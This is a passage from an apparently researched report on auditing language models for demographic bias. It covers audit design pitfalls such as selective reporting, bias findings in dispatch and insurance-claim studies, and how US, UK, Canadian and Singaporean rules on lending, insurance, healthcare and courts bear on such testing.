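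These gaps may be partly due to chance, since 250 résumés is a small sample for detecting differences of this size. The simulated manager may also judge differently from a person. But the wording of some summaries differed. Qwen2-7B described an applicant as "dedicated and compassionate" with a white name, but only as "dedicated" with a Hispanic name.

The second experiment tested red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Seven models each wrote 1,000 hostile questions, and the researchers used these questions to compare how often four chatbots gave toxic answers about women. Llama3-8B ranked worst overall but best on the questions written by Mistral-7B, so a developer who used only Mistral-7B would have chosen the wrong chatbot.

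In the third, the researchers placed hostile questions about gay people after zero, one, three or five ordinary exchanges about mathematics or health. Gemma-2-2B looked more biased than the larger Gemma-2-9B when there was no earlier conversation, but the larger model looked more biased when there was. A lender with a customer chatbot should therefore test whole conversations.

The fourth experiment used an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3, and varied a setting that controls how closely it follows familiar images. At a value of 3, a classifier gave pictures of white, Black, Asian and Latina women similar scores for sexual content. From about 7 upwards, the scores for Latina women were far higher. The experiment shows that a result at one setting may not hold at another, but it doesn't show that settings in a language model have the same effect.

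### Choosing the test one passes

With so many possible designs, an organisation can run several and publish the one its model passes. Zollo and colleagues call this "d-hacking" (discrimination hacking). Suppose the lender's model has a real gap that a well-sized audit would detect 80% of the time. If the lender runs five independent audits, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A team can also do this without intending to cheat, since it may keep revising a test that shows a gap, because the result looks like a mistake, and stop when the gap disappears.

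The usual safeguard is to fix the design before running the audit. The auditor writes down the model version, prompt, cues, files, main measure, sample size and margin, and then reports every run. Vohra and Ravikiran, for example, report their extra rankings separately, so readers can see which results came from the original plan.

A plan limits what an organisation can change after seeing the results, but it doesn't guarantee a good test. The main test that Vohra and Ravikiran fixed in advance was too imprecise to answer their question. A lender could also plan a test that is easy to pass, with a few clear-cut files and a name that barely affects the model's output. Someone independent of the lender should review the plan before the first run.

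### Clear and ambiguous emergency calls

The choice of cases can largely determine the verdict. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models assign one of five priority levels to invented emergency calls. They wrote 15 pairs of calls in English and Mandarin. In some pairs, one call described a suspect as a Black man and the other gave no race. In others, only one call included signs that a person was Muslim, or the two calls gave a person a different sex. Each model judged each version 30 times with slightly different opening and closing phrases, producing 19,800 outputs.

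The average difference between versions was 0.015 levels in the six scenarios involving violence in progress, such as a stabbing, and 0.207 in the nine more ambiguous ones, such as a man loitering near a monument or a bag left in a subway station. All 34 differences of half a level or more came from the ambiguous scenarios. The researchers appear to have grouped the scenarios after seeing the results, which may exaggerate the contrast. But the pattern makes sense because, as in the pain study, cues can do little to change a clear-cut decision.

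The direction of the effect also varied. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the average priority models gave to an abandoned bag, by 0.385 levels in English, but lowered it in the monument scenario, mainly because of a few models. Models gave English calls about being followed home a lower priority when the caller said the man was Black.

The results also depended on language. The average effect of sex was 0.079 levels in English and 0.154 in Mandarin, while the average effect of race was 0.109 in English and 0.055 in Mandarin. These averages measure the size of the effects but not their direction, and they come from only 15 scenarios, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, a hospital or police service that works in two languages cannot rely on an audit in only one of them.

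### What a null result allows a lender to claim

Suppose the lender's audit used 2,000 pairs of ordinary loan files, followed a design fixed in advance and detected its planted control. The lender can then use the audit's bound to say that swapping the tested names changes the average denial rate by no more than about 1.2 percentage points for this model version, prompt and type of file. This result supports continuing to use the system but does not rule out harm, since 1.2% of 50,000 applicants is 600 people.

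The result also does not extend to other cues, such as dialect, or to unequal outcomes that a paired-input test cannot detect. It may not even hold when other details in the prompt change. In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues had six models assess 1,388 car insurance claims, varying the claimant's gender and whether the prompt included a name and an account of the accident. When the prompt included both, none of the models treated men and women significantly differently. Under other versions of the prompt, three models showed disparities involving non-binary claimants or claimants who had not specified a gender. GPT-4o, for example, awarded $128 to $288 more to claimants of unspecified gender when the prompt included a name. Without the name, that difference disappeared and the model favoured non-binary claimants over men.

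A new model version can also change the result. Huang and colleagues found seven significant disparities in GPT-4o and only one in GPT-5. An update could also worsen disparities, so the lender has to repeat the audit for a new version instead of relying on the old result.

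## Rules for lenders and insurers

Most of the financial rules in force in December 2026 require a result, such as equal treatment or an accurate reason for denial, and let the firm choose how to test for it. Some US insurance regulators are more specific about testing. New York's regulator lists statistical measures, and Colorado's has drafted a threshold above which an insurer must investigate.

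### What Regulation B still requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers the personal loans in the running example, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply with it. From 1977 the regulation recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test", but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, has now removed the test. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in force since 21 July, a neutral factor violates the Act only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm a group. The lender's 15-point approval gap comes from incomes, so it does not violate the regulation, even if the lender cannot justify its income rule.

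Several duties remain, and each calls for different evidence:

| Duty | What would break it | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat applicants equally | A different decision or price because of a protected characteristic | Paired-input test |
| Avoid intentional proxies | A neutral factor chosen or used to favour or harm a group | Records of why each factor and instruction is in the system |
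| Avoid discouraging applicants | A statement implying that a person's group will count against them | Paired conversations with the lender's chatbot |
| Explain denials | A vague or inaccurate reason | Reruns with the cited fact changed |
| Limit the use of age | An unvalidated score that uses age, or one that marks down people of 62 or over | Default rates in each score band, and a paired-input test of age |

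The CFPB did not change the commentary that makes disparate treatment illegal even when nobody consciously intends to discriminate. This clearly covers a model that responds to a line stating the applicant's race. Names and dialects are harder to classify. If a model penalizes the name Tyrone, the applicant would call that unequal treatment by race, while the lender could call the name a neutral factor that nobody chose with any group in mind. No court appears to have decided which is right for a language model.

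An audit can become evidence of intent to discriminate. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. On that reasoning, if a lender or insurer keeps using a model after an audit finds a gap between groups, that helps a claimant show intent but does not prove it.

The duty not to discourage applicants has become narrower. Decisions about where to open branches or advertise no longer count as discouragement on their own, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. A violation now requires a statement that the lender knows, or should know, would lead a reasonable person to expect a denial or worse terms because of their group. One of the CFPB's examples is telling a retired person not to bother applying, which a chatbot could easily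 do. An auditor can test for this by having simulated customers mention their retirement or religion, pairing each with a customer who doesn't, and asking people to read the replies.

### Self-tests that stay confidential

Regulation B lets lenders ask personal loan applicants about their race for a self-test, as long as they don't use the data in credit decisions. A self-test is a study that checks compliance and produces information not already in the lender's files.

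The results are privileged, so a government agency or an applicant cannot use them in a discrimination case. In return, the lender has to correct any likely violation the test finds. It loses the privilege if it publishes the results or relies on them in its defence.

A paired-input test should qualify for the privilege because the model's answers to the altered files exist nowhere else, but a comparison of past approval rates does not, since the lender can calculate it from existing records. The privilege therefore favours the test that matters most under the new rule. It also gives lenders a reason not to publish their results, which may be partly why so much of the public evidence comes from academics without access to a live system.

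### Testing the reasons for a denial

The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists the denial notice among the parts of the regulation that the CFPB did not change. A lender must give the specific principal reasons for a denial, or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that an applicant did not meet internal standards or reach a minimum score is not specific enough. The reasons must also describe factors that the lender actually considered. The model in the mortgage audit that cited credit history would have failed that requirement, because its prompt contained no credit history.

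This duty applies to every denied applicant, so a lender that gives all groups equally false reasons still breaks it.

The auditor can test a stated reason for denial by changing the fact it cites. Suppose the lender's model has denied 100 applicants in each of two groups for having too much debt. The auditor lowers the debt in each file to a level the policy plainly allows, changes nothing else and reruns the model. It now approves 85 applicants in group A and 65 in group B. Debt seems to have mattered in most cases, though the auditor should also rerun the unchanged files to see how many decisions flip anyway.

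The 15 and 35 files that the model still denies need a closer look. Some of those applicants may have had a second problem serious enough to justify denial, in which case the letter should probably have named it. In other files, the model may have cited debt without good reason. If that happened more often in group B, its members received less reliable explanations.

Outsiders will have less data for such tests on small-business loans. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes a second rule, issued in May 2026, that removed prices and denial reasons from what lenders must report about these loans. Agarwal and colleagues could compare their models' denial reasons with lenders' only because public mortgage records include the lenders' reasons.

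### The lawsuits and the Fair Housing Act

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the change to Regulation B. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in May 2026 with the advocacy group Rise Economy and two firms, BLDS and SolasAI, that test lenders' models for disparities. The blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. It predicts that the losing side will appeal and says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

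The courts will have to decide whether the Act itself covers effects. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), they do not have to defer to the CFPB's reading of it. A lender that stops measuring outcomes now would have no figures for this period if the plaintiffs won.

Mortgage lenders have a more immediate reason to keep auditing, because the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims. NCLC notes that the Act also covers loans to improve or maintain a home. If the lender in the running example finances both cars and new roofs, only the roof loans fall under the Act. The lender therefore needs approval rates for each loan purpose, an impact ratio for the roof loans, and evidence that the income rule predicts repayment on those loans. The Act does not cover age or marital status, so a gap between older and younger borrowers would not support a claim under it.

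State law can also extend outcome claims to car loans. New Jersey's rule does so, but the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

### Model validation and the gap for generative AI

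Bank supervisors also expect banks to manage model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions from a faulty or misused model. The main US guidance was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7. The three federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

At the centre of the guidance is validation, a check on whether a model performs as expected. It has three parts, which a bank could apply to a credit scorecard as follows:

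1. **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the design, the data and the assumptions, for example whether years in a job should earn points.
2. **Outcomes analysis.** They compare predicted defaults with actual ones.
3. **Ongoing monitoring.** They check whether the scorecard still works as customers and products change.

None of these steps requires comparing groups. But the second already matches predictions with results, so a bank that knows or can estimate its borrowers' groups could split the same data by group and obtain much of the error-rate comparison that a bias audit needs.

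A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to choose suitable controls for those systems through their wider risk management. In a loan application, for example, if a language model reads bank statements and passes an income figure to a scorecard, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model. If the language model misreads irregular earnings, and one group has more of them, even a sound scorecard will produce biased results. The bank can avoid this gap by validating the whole process, which the guidance does not prevent.

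The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Even for traditional models, the Federal Reserve states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act on violations of law and on unsafe practices. The guidance also covers models from outside vendors, and a bank should understand their design and check their results even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

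The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance. In the same notice, the OCC announced that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. By June, examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

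In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these systems, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is a recent executive order's term for what the law had called artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, and suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm. For example, a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting (OCC, 2026). By that reasoning, a lender's model that denies applications needs closer control than one that edits the denial letters.

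Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's sixteen components. Model risk principles "may be instructive" for generative AI, with adjustments for models that give varying answers or that a vendor keeps updating. Banks' legal duties stay the same. The law firm stresses that the framework sets no requirements for banks, so an examiner can ask how a bank tested its model but cannot cite a test the framework required. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports an objection from Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, that the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons.

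State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them small. In September, their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### What mortgage buyers require by contract

Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, two companies under federal control, buy a large share of US mortgages and can set conditions for the lenders that sell to them. Since March 2026, Freddie Mac has required lenders that use AI to have written policies for managing the risks of AI, monitor their systems and audit them regularly. Fannie Mae has its own AI governance requirements.

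These are contract terms, so a lender that ignores them risks losing its ability to sell loans, whereas a bank can depart from SR 26-2 without criticism. They also cover generative AI. But neither company has set a maximum gap between groups, so a lender could have thorough policies and logs and still not know whether its model treats applicants equally.

### The Massachusetts settlement

In a July 2025 settlement, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million after an investigation by the Massachusetts attorney general. The settlement gives a clearer idea of what an enforcer expects a lender to test. Earnest's underwriting model was not a language model, but the alleged faults could occur in one.

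The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The state also alleged that Earnest had automatically denied some applicants because of their immigration status, given some people inaccurate reasons for denial, and failed to test its models for disparate impact.

A paired-input test that changed only applicants' names would probably have missed the college factor. An auditor would have to compare the gap in outcomes and the accuracy of the repayment predictions with and without that factor. The settlement requires Earnest to run fair-lending tests, keep records of its models and report to the attorney general, but it does not specify how large a disparity is acceptable.

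### Colorado's thresholds for life insurers

Insurers are allowed to charge riskier customers more, so insurance law prohibits only "unfair" discrimination, which traditionally means treating people differently when their expected costs are the same.

Colorado's SB 21-169, passed in 2021, bars insurers from discriminating unfairly through outside consumer data, such as credit scores or social media activity, or through models that use such data. Under the law, a worse outcome for a protected group is unfair if it goes beyond what the data's link to losses and costs can justify. The law would cover a language model that searches an applicant's social media, but it might not cover one that reads only the application form.

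Colorado's governance rules have applied to life insurers since 2023 and to car and health insurers since October 2025. The testing rule has taken longer. The state published a draft for life insurance in September 2023 and had still not adopted it two years later. It remains the most specific of these texts, with four steps:

1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity with the version of BISG that also uses first names.
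2. Compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with those for white applicants, adjusting for the type and size of the policy, age, sex and tobacco use.
3. Compare premiums per $1,000 of cover in the same way.
4. If a difference is statistically significant and amounts to at least 5 percentage points in approvals or 5% in premiums, test which of the outside data contribute to it.

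Suppose an insurer approves 90% of 1,000 white applicants and 84% of 1,000 Black applicants who are alike in the adjusted factors. The 6-point gap is significant (z is about 4.0), so the insurer has to investigate, even though the impact ratio of 0.93 would easily pass the four-fifths rule. With only 100 applicants per group, the same rates would give a z of about 1.3, and the insurer could stop. A small insurer could have a large disparity for years without reaching the fourth step, unless it pooled several years of data.

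Errors in inferred race can also hide a gap that exceeds the threshold. At the error rates found among North Carolina voters, a true gap of 7 points would appear as about 4.6 and trigger no investigation. Insurers could reduce the problem by using the estimated probabilities for each race instead of assigning each person to one group, or by asking a sample of applicants their race.

### Insurance rules in other states

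New York's insurance regulator issued guidance in 2024 on the use of AI and outside data in underwriting and pricing. It lists suitable measures of bias, including the impact ratio and the standardised mean difference, but sets no cut-off for them. Under the guidance, an insurer that finds a disproportionate effect should look for a legitimate explanation and then for a less discriminatory alternative. These steps resemble those in a disparate impact claim, but the insurer takes them before any lawsuit is filed.

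Many other states rely on a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) issued in December 2023. About half the states had adopted it by 2025. It requires insurers to have a written programme for managing AI, including vendors' systems. It also encourages them to test for errors and bias, but doesn't specify a test or a threshold.

The NAIC has since developed an evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires that regulators can send to insurers, and twelve states signed up for a pilot in 2026. The questions cover how widely an insurer uses AI, how it governs its systems, which systems are high-risk and what data the systems use. Regulators could use the answers to decide where a bias audit is needed, but the answers don't replace an audit, because an insurer can describe its governance accurately without having compared any outcomes.

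### The UK, Canada and Singapore

Three financial regulators outside the United States apply broader rules to AI, and none has set a numerical threshold:

| Regulator | Main text | What it names | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023 | An outcome | Covered, like any other method |
| Canada's banking and insurance supervisor (OSFI) | Guideline E-23, published in September 2025 and effective from May 2027 | A process of validation and monitoring | Covered as a model |
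| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Draft guidelines on AI risk, published in November 2025 | A process, with a choice of fairness measures in separate tools | Covered explicitly, including agents |

The FCA has declined to write special rules for AI. Under the Consumer Duty, firms must deliver good outcomes for retail customers and monitor whether some groups do worse than others. The lender's natural evidence is a comparison of approvals, prices and complaints between groups, with an explanation of any gap. The lender also needs a paired-input test because the Equality Act applies. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the FCA to publish practical guidance on AI by the end of the year because firms were unsure how the existing rules applied.

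Like SR 26-2, Canada's guideline calls for validation before use and monitoring afterwards, but its definition of a model includes AI. A Canadian bank must therefore validate its language model. It must also manage the risk of bias, and it chooses how to measure that bias.

Singapore offers firms the most help with choosing a fairness measure. In 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published principles saying that AI-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless the firm can justify them. Veritas, a later project with banks and insurers, produced methods and open-source software for checking decisions against this standard. The firm decides which kind of mistake would do the most harm, picks a fairness measure to match and records why. For example, a lender worried about turning away good borrowers would compare how often each group is wrongly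 denied. The method was built for conventional models with a clear prediction to check, so a lender would first have to convert a language model's free text into a score or decision.

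## Rules for healthcare, courts and legal work

US hospitals have to look for clinical tools that could discriminate and try to reduce the risk. Courts and law firms mostly work under rules that forbid discrimination but don't require anyone to test for it.

### The federal rule on clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Medicare payments count as federal money (DLA Piper, 2024), so the section covers almost every hospital. It also covers programmes that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs.

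In 2024 HHS added a nondiscrimination rule on "patient care decision support tools", 45 CFR 92.210 (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024). According to National Law Review, HHS became aware of the problem through states' use of AI in their plans for rationing care during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Paragraph (a) prohibits discrimination through the use of such a tool, whatever its inputs, so it can cover tools that rely on proxies such as medical costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. The software did not use race, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Correcting this disparity would have raised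 the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Paragraph (b) gives hospitals an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" a protected characteristic. Read literally, the duty would not cover the cost-prediction software, because costs don't measure race.

Paragraph (c) requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each tool it has identified. The hospital does not have to eliminate the risk or stop using age and sex. The American Hospital Association (AHA) had urged HHS not to deter beneficial uses of algorithms.

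The prohibition took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025. It is now doubtful that HHS would apply the prohibition to unintentional racial disparities. Section 1557 borrows its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, and in July HHS (2026) ended disparate impact liability under its Title VI regulations. HHS did not invite public comment first, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. Paragraphs (b) and (c) are less exposed to this change because they require a hospital to act on a risk, before anyone has proved intent or harm.

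### Language models and free-text notes

The rule covers any tool, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decision-making. This includes a model that uses a nurse's notes to rank emergency patients, and one that summarises the notes if a doctor relies on the summary. In the preamble to the rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), HHS excluded tools for billing and scheduling but included those that help decide whether a plan should cover a patient's treatment.

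Paragraph (b) is harder to apply to a language model because its only input is text, whereas a conventional risk score has a field for age. A hospital would seem to have only a weak argument that none of the model's inputs "measures" anything, since a note that begins "62-year-old Haitian woman" gives age, national origin and sex as clearly as three separate fields would. No court appears to have ruled on this, and a hospital that won the argument would still be subject to paragraph (a).

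The regulation defines national origin to include the linguistic characteristics of a national origin group. A mention of a Creole interpreter or a quotation in the patient's own English could therefore count as a sign of national origin, so a hospital has a legal reason to test how its model responds to language as well as to names.

The same regulation is much more specific about translation. If a hospital uses machine translation for a text that is critical to a patient's rights or care, or where accuracy is essential, a qualified human translator has to review the translation. A hospital that uses a language model to translate discharge instructions therefore cannot substitute a good audit result for human review.

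### "Reasonable efforts" as a test

HHS listed four considerations in the preamble for judging whether a hospital has made reasonable efforts to identify risky tools:

- its size and resources
- whether it uses the tool as the developer intended or has customised it
- whether the developer gave it information about possible discrimination
- whether it has a process for evaluating its tools

The process can consist of asking the developer questions, reading medical journals or analysing complaints, so the rule does not require every hospital to run its own bias audit. A rural clinic that uses an unmodified product could probably comply by getting the vendor's test results and recording complaints.

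When a large hospital writes its own triage prompt for a general-purpose model, the developer has probably never tested that use, and published audits cover other prompts. A paired-input test is then the obvious way for the hospital to make a reasonable effort.

Suppose the hospital searches 1,000 recent triage notes. All give the patient's age and sex, and 140 mention race. Its clinicians find no case in which race should affect urgency, so the hospital deletes race from the notes before the model receives them. It keeps sex, which sometimes matters, and tests the model on male and female versions of 2,000 notes, leaving out complaints for which the clinicians expect the answer to differ by sex.

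The model rates only the woman less urgent in 110 pairs and only the man less urgent in 50. This gap of 3 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, since McNemar's statistic is 60²/160, or 22.5. The hospital rewrites the prompt to state the criteria for each urgency level and tests another 2,000 notes. The counts are now 70 and 62, which reduces the gap to 0.4 points, with an equivalence bound of about 1.3 points.

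The rule sets no threshold for deciding whether 1.3 points is acceptable. The hospital should record who accepted that figure and why, and repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes, because the duty to identify risks is ongoing.

### What *Tennessee v. Kennedy* changed

On 22 October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi declared in *Tennessee v. Kennedy* that HHS had exceeded its authority in the 2024 regulation by interpreting sex discrimination to include discrimination based on gender identity (Guirola, 2025). The court vacated several provisions, but only to the extent that they adopted that interpretation, and section 92.210 was not among them.

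HHS confirmed in a Federal Register (2026) notice on 2 June that it cannot enforce the vacated provisions and that the regulation's other provisions "remain in force". In its press release, HHS promised to keep enforcing the protections against discrimination by race, colour, national origin, age and disability, and the sex discrimination protections that the ruling did not affect. Hospitals should read the judgment alongside the regulation, because the online code still included the vacated wording in July 2026.

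The ruling limits what an audit can show under 92.210 because it vacated, among other provisions, the part of the definition of sex discrimination that included gender identity. If a model recommends mental health assessments more often for transgender patients, HHS can no longer treat that as sex discrimination based on gender identity under this regulation, although state law may prohibit it. The regulation still covers differences between men and women.

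Section 92.210 therefore appears to be in force, but HHS seems not to have published a case under it. A finding that HHS (2026) announced in September under Title VI and Section 1557 concerned admissions to Duke's medical school, not clinical software. Patients can sue over intentional discrimination under Section 1557. Under the reasoning of *Sandoval*, though, they probably cannot sue merely because a hospital skipped the steps in paragraphs (b) and (c), since those duties come from the regulation and not the statute. Enforcement of the testing duty therefore depends largely on HHS.

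### The end of the model card rule

Until late December 2026, a hospital can get some of the information it needs from its health-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies this software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

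Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to disclose 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's use of demographic data and a description of its training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The disclosures, often called model cards, also have fields for measures of validity and fairness. A language model would probably count as a predictive tool if the software's developer supplied it to support decisions, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI*. The rule would not require a model card for a model that a hospital rented directly from an AI company.

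ONC has now abolished the requirement. Its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14, but it still removes the model cards. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that both the disclosure duty and a related duty to manage risks end on 28 December.

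ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety, not doctors. For bias audits, this is the stronger argument, because error rates by group are useful to a purchasing committee but not to a doctor treating one patient.

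The change also weakens the rule ONC relies on. Under the preamble to 92.210, a hospital's duty depends partly on what the developer has told it about possible discrimination. If developers disclose less, more hospitals can plausibly say they didn't know about it. A hospital can still ask for the 31 attributes in its purchase contract and require an update with each new version.

Hospitals also need records of what happens after the model answers. Nonalgorithmic describes WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%. Reviewers must therefore have reversed at least 58% of the initial non-approvals (22 of every 38). The figures are not split by demographic group. If reviewers reversed non-approvals more often for one group than for another, equal approval rates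 from the AI could still lead to unequal care.

### Medical devices and hospital accreditation

Some clinical software is a medical device under US law and needs the FDA's permission before sale. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the FDA recommended that developers report performance separately for subgroups such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. The recommendation is not binding, and the FDA set no limit on how much performance may differ between subgroups.

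Subgroup figures are useful only if the groups are large enough. Suppose a tool detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 90% of 900 white patients who have it and 85% of 60 Black patients who have it. The 95% interval is 88% to 92% for white patients but about 76% to 94% for Black patients. A developer who reports these figures has not shown whether the tool works equally well for both groups.

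Many language models used in hospitals never go through this process. Software that only supports a doctor's decision can fall outside the definition of a device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on such software. In August it published a discussion paper on the risks and benefits of generative AI in patient care and asked for comments (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).

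The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance recommends that hospitals assess tools for bias, ask vendors how they tested the tools, and keep monitoring them after deployment. It is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation for failing to test a language model. But HHS or a court could use the guidance to help decide what counts as a reasonable effort.

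### What courts forbid

California's Rule of Court 10.430 is the clearest court rule on generative AI. It required courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. The policy must prohibit using generative AI to "unlawfully discriminate against or disparately impact individuals or communities" on grounds that include race, sex, age, disability and socioeconomic status. Court staff must also take reasonable steps to remove biased content from any AI material they use.

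The rule covers unequal effects, a standard many federal agencies have abandoned, but it does not require courts to test for them. A clerk reading one summary can remove an insulting phrase but cannot tell whether the model would have described a white defendant more favourably.

Rule 10.430 also does not cover the decisions with the highest stakes, such as bail and sentencing. It applies to court staff, and to judges only for tasks outside their role in deciding cases. For rulings, California has a separate standard, 10.80, which contains similar principles as advice. Under the Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in effect since January 2025, judges may use AI but remain fully responsible for their decisions.

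Judges everywhere in the United States also have a general duty to be impartial. Rule 2.3 of the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, requires judges to work without bias and to stop their staff from showing it. A judge who knowingly relied on a biased model could break this rule, but judges might not know a model is biased if they have never checked it.

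European guidance is similar. In 2018 the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice adopted an ethical charter on AI, with non-discrimination as one of five principles. The charter calls on developers and users to ensure that their methods do not reproduce or worsen discrimination, and to consider corrective measures if they find any. In its guidance for judges, the judiciary of England and Wales warns that a language model's output will reflect biases in its training data. Neither document sets binding rules on testing, unlike the EU's AI Act, which classes many judicial and medical systems as high-risk.

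### *Loomis* and the use of risk scores

The leading US case on algorithms in sentencing is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, which rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge referred to them when sentencing him to six years in prison.

Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula, that the scores described groups rather than him, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports to warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS rated minority offenders too high, and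 that Wisconsin had not yet completed a study of how well the tool worked on its own population.

The court knew of a possible racial disparity and the lack of a local study, but it ordered a warning instead of a test. It also accepted that men and women reoffend at different rates and that including sex made the scores more accurate. A paired-input test showing different scores for a man and a woman would therefore not have been enough by itself to win the case.

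*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin courts, and it applies poorly to language models. Loomis could check the answers that went into his COMPAS score, but a defendant has no similar list of answers to check when a language model reads the whole case file. The court's safeguards also depend on the judge knowing how much weight to give the score, which is harder if the model influences the judge through the wording of a summary.

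In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada came closer to imposing a duty to test. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected to the prison service's use of psychological and risk assessment tools that nobody had shown to be valid for Indigenous people. The court held that the service, which had known of the concern for years, had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. The ruling was based on that statute, but it is simple to apply to a language model the court's reasoning that an institution must investigate when it knows a tool may be less accurate for one group.

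A few US statutes already require tests of conventional risk tools. A 2019 California law requires agencies that use pretrial risk assessment tools to validate them at least every three years and publish information on any bias by sex, race or ethnicity. The law would arguably apply if a language model produced the risk score, but probably not if the model only summarised the police report for the judge.

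Outcome statistics may not help a defendant much without a statute like California's Racial Justice Act of 2020, which lets defendants challenge racially unequal sentences even if they can't prove intent. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a study of Georgia murder cases found that killers of white victims were far more likely to receive a death sentence. The US Supreme Court upheld Warren McCleskey's sentence because the study did not prove discrimination in his own case. A paired-input test can examine an individual case by rerunning the defendant's file with only the race changed, but a constitutional claim would still require proof of intent.

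### Lawyers' duties

The ABA's Model Rule 8.4(g) makes it professional misconduct for lawyers to discriminate in their practice when they know, or reasonably should know, that they are doing so. Many states have not adopted it. The rule also leaves lawyers free to accept or decline clients under the ordinary rules, so it may do little for people whom an intake model turns away.

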